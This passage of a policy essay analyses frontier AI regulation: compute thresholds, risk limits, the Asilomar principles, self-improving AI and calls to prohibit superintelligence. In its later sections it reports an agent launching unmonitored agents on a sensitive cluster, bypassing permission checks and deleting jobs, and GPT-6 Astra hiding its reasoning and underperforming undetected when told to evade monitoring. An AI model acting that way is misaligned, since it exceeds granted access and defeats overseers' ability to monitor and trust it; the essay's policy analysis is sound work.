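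The best-known failure was California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. Druzin and colleagues note that a legislative analysis described the bill's aim as preventing catastrophic harm from "AI models so advanced that they are not yet known to exist". Few official documents have come closer to putting capability caution into law. Druzin and colleagues argue that governments already have a duty to act, because human rights law protects the right to life and the precautionary principle is a general principle of international law. They concede that lawyers dispute the precautionary principle's exact content. Even if governments do have this duty, it would be hard to derive any particular risk limit from it.

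Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* states that no law requires a developer's safety practices to "adequately address the risks" of the most advanced AI. This is accurate for the three states but too strong for Europe, where the duty to mitigate systemic risk binds even companies that don't sign the code. The group also describes the bluntest intervention so far, in June 2026, when the Trump administration effectively restricted the deployment of Anthropic's most capable models and asked OpenAI to withhold GPT-5.6 temporarily. The intervention didn't rely on any of the state laws, and it imposed an outside limit that the companies couldn't have read in advance.

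That same month, Anthropic asked Congress to require independent safety tests for the most powerful models, according to Reuters' *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws* (2026). TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) reports that the company's draft bill would let the government block models that threaten more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. OpenAI's framework covers "foreseeable and material risks" of harm on nearly the same scale. Both texts give the size of the harm as a number but describe its probability only with words such as "threaten" or "material". Regulators could agree on the 50 deaths and still disagree about whether a 1% chance of them is enough to block a model.

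### Compute as a trigger

A law on advanced AI has to specify which models it covers. The EU and California both use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The EU threshold is 10<sup>25</sup> operations and California's is 10<sup>26</sup>. A developer can calculate this number before training starts, but nobody can test what a model can do until it exists.

On 4 December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, gave lawmakers a reason to doubt the higher figure. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), he disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) quotes the article as adding that many used "considerably less", and notes Anthropic's clarification that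 the figures include all stages of training.

A law that covers only models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOPs of compute would therefore miss some of the world's most capable models. Kaplan's statement doesn't apply to every model, and Anthropic's largest may well be above the threshold. But IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, quotes his colleague Sam McCandlish as saying that relying on this threshold alone had already left the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents outside regulation.

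By exempting every model trained with fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the threshold implicitly assumes that no such model can be dangerous enough to need regulation. This assumption about the limits of capability may have been reasonable when legislators chose the number, but it was the kind that Asilomar Principle 19 warned against, and better training methods have undermined it. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) had called compute "an imperfect proxy for risk" and predicted that efficiency gains would weaken that proxy.

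If training becomes *g* times more efficient each year, reaching a given capability takes a tenth of the compute after ln 10 / ln *g* years. Bengio and colleagues put *g* at 2.5 in 2024, which gives about two and a half years. If *g* were 6, it would take 15 months. Since June 2026 Anthropic has recommended lowering the threshold to 10<sup>25</sup>, but that would restore the original coverage only for a similar period.

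A lower threshold also catches more models that pose little danger. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) estimated that 103 to 306 models would exceed 10<sup>25</sup> operations by the end of 2028. Counting the operations is also becoming harder. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* explains that the first stage of training, when a model learns from a huge body of text, used to account for 90% to 99% of all training operations. Developers now also use large models to produce training data for smaller ones, and the usual count for the smaller model may leave out the operations the larger one used to produce that data.

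Compute is still useful for deciding whom to test. A law could require every developer that trains a model with more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP to run a short set of tests, and apply the expensive duties only to models that show dangerous capabilities. Regulators would also need the power to include a model below the threshold if other evidence showed it was dangerous. McCandlish favours similar rules that consider a model's actual abilities and how fast AI is speeding up research.

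OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed another measure, pretraining loss, which shows how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Laboratories would agree not to pass a given level until they could monitor their models well enough. Pretraining loss tracks capability more closely than compute does, since it reflects better methods as well as more computing power. But Kaplan, who welcomed the idea, points out that it doesn't depend on the later stage of training, in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems by trial and error. A model could become much better at hacking during that stage while its pretraining loss stayed the same.

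### The case against stronger demands

People who oppose risk limits often start with what society would lose. Suppose a medical AI system would save 1,000 lives a month, and a regulator delays it by six months for safety tests. The delay leads to 6,000 deaths. If the worst outcome is a disaster that kills 100,000 people, the delay is worthwhile only if it lowers the probability of that disaster by more than 6 percentage points, which few tests could achieve. If the disaster could kill a billion people, a reduction of 0.0006 percentage points is enough. The objection therefore holds against long delays for systems whose possible damage is modest, but not for systems that could cause a catastrophe, provided that the tests reduce the risk at all.

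Brookings objected in July 2025 that catastrophic systems were too remote to justify much expense. It said there was "plenty of time" because there was "not a shred of evidence" that AI agents were close to doing AI research even at the level of an ordinary human technician. By October 2026, METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, was investigating how much AI had sped up research inside Anthropic. A government that had planned on the Brookings view would have lost a year of preparation. Under the triggered rules of Bengio and colleagues, it could have accepted the same forecast in 2025 without losing anything, because the duties would have applied when tests showed the forecast was wrong.

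METR's investigation also supports a more serious objection, that nobody can measure the risks the limits refer to. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that much of the confidential evidence "had multiple plausible interpretations" and that both METR's and Anthropic's researchers were significantly uncertain about it. Anthropic also left most of the evidence METR had found most informative out of the published version, to avoid helping competitors. If specialists with unusual access can't agree on what the evidence means, compliance with a limit such as "a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe" can't be checked the way compliance with a speed limit can.

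Bengio and colleagues would reply that this is why the burden of proof matters. When measurements are poor, the party with the burden loses, and they would rather that be the developer than the public. At least for weaker models, developers can meet the burden without estimating tiny probabilities, by showing that a model fails at every step of making a weapon even when experts help it. The objection is strongest for models that can do those steps, because the developer then has to show that its safeguards work, which is much harder. A regulator who demanded near-certainty would ban such models, so the law needs a stated standard of evidence as well as a stated limit, and none of the American state laws has such a standard.

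Large companies can also use strict rules to keep out small ones. David Sacks, a technology investor who has served as President Trump's AI adviser, made this argument about Anthropic's draft bill and its threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> operations, warning that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). If compliance costs $5 million a year, a company with $500 million in revenue spends 1% of its revenue on it, while a start-up with $10 million spends 50%. Kumar and Manning's forecast supports Sacks's point that the number of affected models will grow.

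McCandlish answers that a lower threshold would probably affect Anthropic more than most developers, because he believes it trains its models more efficiently and so has more of them between the two thresholds. That makes the proposal look less self-serving, although Anthropic can afford the tests more easily than a start-up. New York reserves its main duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which protects start-ups, but a model's danger doesn't depend on its maker's revenue. A small company with a model that could help someone start an epidemic should have to test it too. A public body could pay for those tests, which would answer Sacks without exempting the model.

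Others object that a pause would let rival countries catch up. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* replies that six months is too short for that, and that nobody wins by building a system they can't control. Whether six months is too short depends on the size of the lead. A country two years ahead could stop alone and stay ahead, but one three months ahead would fall behind. The letter asked for a verifiable pause that included "all key actors", so this objection is less about the proposal itself than about how likely everyone would be to join.

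### Asilomar again, in 2026

In April 2026 more than 100 experts met at Asilomar to discuss AI and weapons of mass destruction. *The Asilomar Principles for Governing AI Applications in Nuclear and Biological Security* (Berke, Herzog and colleagues, 2026) sets out seven principles that the conference's secretariat adopted afterwards. The secretariat drew on the discussions but, unlike the organisers in 2017, didn't need 90% of the participants to approve each sentence, and its wording is firmer than theirs.

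The fourth principle keeps the proportional formula. It calls for AI developers to assess new capabilities before release and "support stronger oversight as risks increase". This is close to commensurate mitigation, but it scales oversight instead of effort and makes a named group responsible. It doesn't specify how much oversight a given risk requires, and a company could "support" oversight with only a public statement.

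Nuclear weapons are subject to a fixed ban instead of a proportionate rule. AI systems "must not initiate, authorize, or otherwise cause" their use, however small the probability of an error or large the military advantage. Berke and colleagues evidently did not want a decision that could kill hundreds of millions of people within an hour to depend on a calculation of expected impact. A fixed ban is also easier to verify than a proportionate rule, since an inspector can check whether a human has to authorise a launch.

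A third rule puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to change intelligence systems or the networks that control nuclear forces. New systems should enter service "only when they are shown to decrease the risk of nuclear weapons use". This is stricter than the usual form of strong precaution, because a system that is merely as safe as the old one would not qualify. Suppose a new early-warning system seems to produce half as many false alarms as the current one but might fail in ways nobody has seen before. If the tests are inconclusive, the old system stays in service, even though it may be more dangerous.

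## Self-improving AI and superintelligence, from strict controls to prohibition

The last two principles on the 2017 Asilomar list are its most absolute, though neither is as absolute as the 2026 rule against letting AI launch nuclear weapons. Principle 22 requires strict controls on AI systems designed to improve or copy themselves rapidly, and Principle 23 allows superintelligence only for widely shared ideals and everyone's benefit. By late 2026, AI was writing most of the code at the leading laboratories and doing a growing share of their research, so the scope of Principle 22 had become a practical question. By then the Future of Life Institute had gone well beyond Principle 23 and called for a prohibition on superintelligence.

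### Whether AI-assisted research counts

Read literally, the Future of Life Institute's Principle 22 is too broad about copying, because it includes any system designed to "self-replicate" in a way that could rapidly increase its quantity. That would include a shop's chatbot that starts extra copies of itself whenever more customers arrive. The part about self-improvement covers too little, because it leaves out tools designed for other purposes, such as Claude, which Anthropic designs largely for paying customers.

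Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reserves the term "recursive self-improvement" for an AI system that can design and develop its own successor fully autonomously, and adds, "We are not there yet." By that definition, the principle does not cover research in which people still choose the experiments, no matter how much of the work AI does. The article also reports that Anthropic's engineers now ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did between 2021 and 2025.

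That figure doesn't mean research goes eight times as fast. Suppose coding used to take 30% of a research project's time and now goes eight times as fast, while everything else takes as long as before. The project then takes 0.7 + 0.3/8, or about 74%, of its former time, a speed-up of 1.36 times. The pace would double only if coding had originally taken about 57% of the time.

A speed-up also has to feed on itself to be recursive. Suppose a laboratory needs six months for each new generation of models. If AI halves that once, every later generation takes three months, and progress is fast but steady. If instead each generation is good enough at research to cut the time for the next one by a fifth, the total time is

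6 + 6 × 0.8 + 6 × 0.8<sup>2</sup> + … = 6 / (1 − 0.8) = 30 months

however many generations there are. No real laboratory could keep this up, because chips take time to make and experiments take time to run, but a great deal could happen before those delays took over.

The arithmetic is the same whether or not a person approves each experiment. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, also thinks human involvement makes little difference. *Close the Gates* (Aguirre, 2024) calls the loop from one generation of AI to the next "mostly human-driven", but he thought the feedback mattered more than whether it came from AI or from the money and talent that AI's success attracts. That view is too broad for Principle 22, since every growing industry attracts money and talent. It would be better to apply strict controls when AI's own contribution could shorten each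 successive round of development, whoever is nominally in charge. Human-led research with AI help would be exempt while its gains looked one-off, and covered once there was credible evidence that they might compound.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is a borderline case of self-improving AI. When OpenAI released it in September 2026, the company said that other models had played a significant role in supervising its training, a first for an OpenAI model, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). AI systems therefore helped to improve an AI system, as OpenAI intended, but people still ran the project.

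### The levels companies have set

OpenAI and Anthropic have both defined capability levels for automated AI research. In the April 2025 version of its framework, OpenAI set its "High" level at a model that helps each researcher about as much as a very capable mid-career research engineer would. The next level, "Critical", was fully automated AI research.

None of the three models in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) had reached High in July 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test of Astra on 41 real bugs from the company's own research experiments, which had taken experienced researchers hours or days to fix. Astra scored 78.05%, equivalent to 32 of the 41, which was below OpenAI's indicative mark for High. It also beat its predecessor at speeding up the training of a small language model on a single chip, though OpenAI cautioned that this doesn't demonstrate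 an ability to design and run training at the largest scale.

Ten weeks later, OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) rated GPT-6.2 Astra High for self-improvement and GPT-6.2 Sol below High, as EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reported. OpenAI released both models the day it published the card, so the High rating did not stop Astra's release.

Anthropic's threshold concerns the pace of progress rather than a model's skills. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers its models as of 15 July. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's review of it, *Anthropic Risk Report*, quotes the threshold, which is reached when AI doubles the pace of progress compared with the rate before AI began to speed it up. Anthropic treats this as an early warning of compounding progress equivalent to multiplying its computing resources by between a thousand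 and ten billion within a year.

Anthropic judged that its models had not yet doubled the pace. The testing organisation METR examined the same section of the report with access to unpublished data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

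Anthropic also tests whether AI could fully replace its research staff. It gives a model problems that the company has already solved, excluding those an earlier model could reliably diagnose, and asks for the root cause of each. Anthropic thinks a score of 85% would indicate a full substitute. Its best model, which it calls Model 2 and uses only internally, scored 62.8%, against 50.3% for Claude Mythos 5. A high score would still leave some doubt, because finding the cause of a known problem is a different skill from choosing which problem to study.

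| Level | What it measures | Where things stand |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Help equal to that of a capable research engineer (2025 definition) | Reached by GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 |
| OpenAI, Critical | Fully automated AI research (2025 definition) | Not reached |
| Anthropic, early warning | AI doubles the pace of AI progress | Not reached by mid-July, according to Anthropic; plausibly reached, according to METR |
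| Anthropic, full substitute | AI could replace all research staff | 62.8% on a test where 85% is the mark |

### What "strict" has meant in practice

Principle 22 gives no example of a strict control, but Anthropic has listed measures it plans to have in place by the time its models reach the early-warning threshold. These include ambitious research projects on protecting its systems from the best-equipped attackers, and logs of all critical development work, which AI would search for signs of trouble. Anthropic also plans to check Claude's behaviour systematically and to have an internal team that finds more ways around its safeguards than outside bug bounty hunters do.

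Mowshowitz thinks these measures would be inadequate even if Anthropic completed them all, because they do little about concentration of power or loss of control. He is right that they don't match the threat, since Anthropic fears AI progress too fast for society to handle and nothing on the list would slow it. He also describes Anthropic's progress on the list as marginal, so if METR's suspicion is correct, the safeguards are already late.

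One incident in the report shows how far practice can fall short of any strict standard. Anthropic wasn't monitoring one employee's use of AI, and that employee gave an agent an open-ended task that involved launching new agents on a computer cluster with very sensitive resources. The new agents ran unmonitored and without the usual permission checks. Anthropic detected and stopped the operation only after other jobs on the cluster had been deleted, apparently by accident.

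OpenAI's controls on its internal use of GPT-6 Astra come closer to the probable intent of Principle 22. The company encrypted the model's saved versions, monitored everything it did with software tools, required it to pass alignment tests before staff could use it, and paused any work that didn't comply. But OpenAI introduced these controls because of Astra's hacking ability and the attack on Hugging Face, not because Astra could speed up AI research. The controls depend partly on reading the model's written reasoning, and OpenAI found that Astra was better than its predecessor at controlling what that reasoning revealed. In tests where OpenAI told it to evade monitoring, Astra could deliberately underperform without being detected.

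Nobody outside the companies decides whether such controls are strict enough. Anthropic wrote its threshold, revised it in 2026 and assessed its own models against it. METR could publish its disagreement, subject to Anthropic's right to redact confidential information, but it couldn't require Anthropic to do anything. Its verdict also came 16 weeks after the date it covered. METR had already disagreed with Anthropic once that year. Its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support the conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low.

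### From shared ideals to a prohibition

Principle 23 is even harder to apply, because it concerns the purpose of a project. It doesn't specify how many people must share an ideal, or who checks that a developer is serving it. It rules out building superintelligence for the benefit of one state or organisation, but it would allow one company to own and control the system as long as everybody benefited.

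The institute's Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025 instead calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, "not lifted before" there is both broad scientific consensus that development will be safe and controllable and "strong public buy-in". *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) contains the full text. The first signatories included Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, along with Steve Bannon, Prince Harry and a former president of Ireland.

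Under the statement, a developer's good intentions don't matter, which is an improvement because almost any developer can claim to have them. But the statement also omits Principle 23's requirement about who benefits. A superintelligence that was safe and popular but enriched only one country would meet both of the statement's conditions and breach Principle 23.

Russell understated the proposal's strictness when he said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but a requirement for adequate safety measures. A company with excellent safety measures would still have to wait until most scientists agreed that they were excellent and the public approved. This is stricter than ordinary strong precaution, under which a developer can proceed once it has supplied enough evidence.

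The institute published the statement with a poll of Americans, in which 64% thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, 73% wanted robust regulation, and 5% supported the current unregulated development. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, concluded that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". The poll doesn't show that, because the other 95% includes people who were undecided or wanted only slightly more regulation. The 64% is better evidence of support for the statement, but it doesn't settle how large a majority would count as strong buy-in, or why the views of Americans should represent everyone else's.

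In 2017, the institute cited the lack of consensus in Principle 19 as a reason to hold no firm belief about how capable AI could become, but the principle did not require anyone to stop building it. In 2025, the institute cited a lack of consensus as the reason to stop. These positions are consistent because the first concerns disagreement about AI's limits and the second concerns disagreement about its safety. Someone who doesn't assume a limit on AI's capabilities has to allow that superintelligence is possible, and if they also doubt that anyone could control it, they have a reason not to build it. But deciding not to build it also requires a judgement that building it wrongly would be worse than going without it, which Principle 19 does not include.

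Under the statement, a large enough minority of scientists could keep a restriction in force, whereas at Asilomar a little over a tenth of the participants could keep a restriction on developers off the list.

### Aguirre's case for closing the gates

Aguirre, one of the institute's founders, explains in his essays how he came to favour stronger measures. In the first, published in 2023 and revised in September 2024, he argued that people should not build general-purpose AI that outperforms human experts: "Not now, perhaps not ever."

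He started from a position similar to capability caution, writing that the only established theoretical limits on a runaway superintelligence were those set by physics and the complexity of the world, and that these lay far above human abilities. But he also made a forecast, which Principle 19 did not. For each of 15 human abilities that AI then lacked or had only weakly, he estimated whether matching people would take more computing power, a combination of known techniques, or something new. For 14 of them, including planning and originality, he put the chance that something new would be needed at 30% or less. The exception was sentience, at 85%, and he doubted that a very capable system would need it. These were his personal estimates, but they explain why he thought there was little time.

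Aguirre then gives four reasons to expect people to lose control. First, nobody knows how to make an AI system care about what people want rather than just understand it. Second, even if somebody did, the system could not always both obey people and do good, because people sometimes ask for harmful things. Third, even an obedient system would be too fast to supervise. He imagines a chief executive whose entire staff work at 100 times the executive's speed, and compares a person commanding a superintelligence to a fern controlling General Motors. Fourth, if one country built a system it could control, its rivals would have strong reasons to intervene.

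More safety research might solve the first of these problems, but not the other three. Principle 22 assumes that strict enough controls exist, but Aguirre had come to think they probably don't for superintelligence. He therefore proposed hard limits on the computing power used to train and run AI.

The later version, *Keep the Future Human*, sets the limits at 10<sup>27</sup> operations for training and 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second for running a model. The American government would first ask companies to stop any training above the limit, then require them to register smaller projects. Large clusters of AI chips would need regular permission from a remote supervisor to keep working. An international agency, modelled on the one that inspects nuclear sites, would later take over. It could lower the limits as training methods improved, or raise them if developers could offer something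 like a proof of safety. Aguirre presents the plan as his own opinion, not the institute's official position.

Below the limits, the rules would depend on how many of three properties a system had: autonomy, generality and intelligence. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is strong only in intelligence, so its developer might need an approved safety case before release but nothing before training. A system strong in two properties would need registration before training and independent audits before release. For a system strong in all three, a national authority would have to approve the safety plan before training began. The proposal supplies much of what Principle 22 lacks, including a body to judge whether safety plans are adequate.

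### Objections to waiting for consensus

Superintelligence is hard to define precisely enough to prohibit. The statement defines it as AI that can outperform "all humans at most cognitive tasks". If someone listed 100 such tasks, a system that beat the best human at 51 of them would count as superintelligence, but it might not if the list included five more tasks at which people excel. Aguirre's definition in *Close the Gates* is much more demanding. It requires a system to surpass experts or whole institutions at nearly all intellectual tasks, and he concedes that there is probably no sharp boundary. His limits on computing power avoid this difficulty.

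Aguirre's limits may be set at the wrong level, though. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 used less than a tenth of his training limit. Some may be closer to it than that suggests, because he would count more than the usual figures do, including the computing power of any larger model that supplied training data. More efficient training would also keep weakening the limit, as it does the thresholds in current laws. The limit on running speed looks generous as well. In 2024 Aguirre estimated that a model like GPT-4 needs 10<sup>15</sup> to 10<sup>16</sup> operations per second to process text as fast as a person. At that rate, his limit would let a developer run 10,000 or more such models as one system, although he had written that many highly capable systems working in parallel would probably amount to a superintelligence.

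Another objection is that scientists may never agree, because they can hardly gather direct evidence that a superintelligence is controllable while nobody is allowed to build one. Drug regulators handle a milder form of this problem with small trials before large ones, and Aguirre's tiers would similarly let researchers study systems below the limits. He also hopes for mathematical proof. Programmers can already prove simple properties of short programs, and AI might extend this to a property such as "a human can always shut this system down". The computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis, at 17 million lines, makes very long proofs of this kind more believable than when he wrote. But a proof covers only the stated property, and nobody knows how to state "does no harm" in mathematics.

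Not all supporters of the prohibition expect it to end. Bengio says researchers must work out how to design systems that are incapable of harming people, which implies he thinks this is possible. The actor Stephen Fry, who also signed, says superintelligence would "by definition" be a power that people could neither understand nor control. If he is right, the first condition for lifting the prohibition can never be met, and the prohibition would be permanent. Aguirre's comparison with the fern suggests the same. A government asked to adopt the statement would need to know whether it was agreeing to a temporary or a permanent prohibition. It would also need to name a body to decide when consensus exists, and say how much dissent that body may overrule.

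Aguirre accepts that cures for diseases will take longer without superintelligence. He replies that waiting has an "enormous asymmetric benefit", because almost everyone will still enjoy the rewards later, whereas a mistake could be final. "Almost everyone" is too strong. About 60 million people die each year, so after a ten-year wait the rewards would come too late for 600 million, or about 7.5% of the people now alive.

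If superintelligence would have prevented a tenth of those deaths, waiting would mean losing 60 million lives. With 8 billion lives at stake, waiting is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points. If superintelligence would have prevented half of them, the threshold rises to 3.75 points. Someone who accepts the 5% or 10% risk from the 2023 survey of AI researchers could support waiting in either case, provided that it removed most of the danger. Someone who puts the whole risk at 1% could support it only in the first case. Counting future generations would strengthen the case for waiting, since a delay would do them little harm compared with never existing.

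Aguirre also thinks people would lose less under the limits than it seems, because AI tools that stay within them can provide most of the benefits. He notes that AlphaFold used about a hundred-thousandth of the computing power that went into GPT-4. Results from 2026 only partly support him. A general-purpose model, not a narrow tool, supplied the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, so restricting general models could prevent a good deal of scientific progress. But that model was not a superintelligence, and a mathematician guided it, which is how Aguirre wants people to use AI.

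Enforcement may be the hardest problem, since a prohibition that binds only some countries or companies lets the others take the lead. Anthropic dropped its own promise to pause in February 2026, largely for this reason. By June, according to *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), it wanted all the laboratories, including itself, to prepare for a coordinated slowdown if models begin building their own successors. This is easier to agree to than the institute's prohibition, because nobody has to slow down yet. But the laboratories would all have to recognise when models had begun to do this, and five months later Anthropic and METR could not agree on whether AI had doubled the pace of research at a single company.
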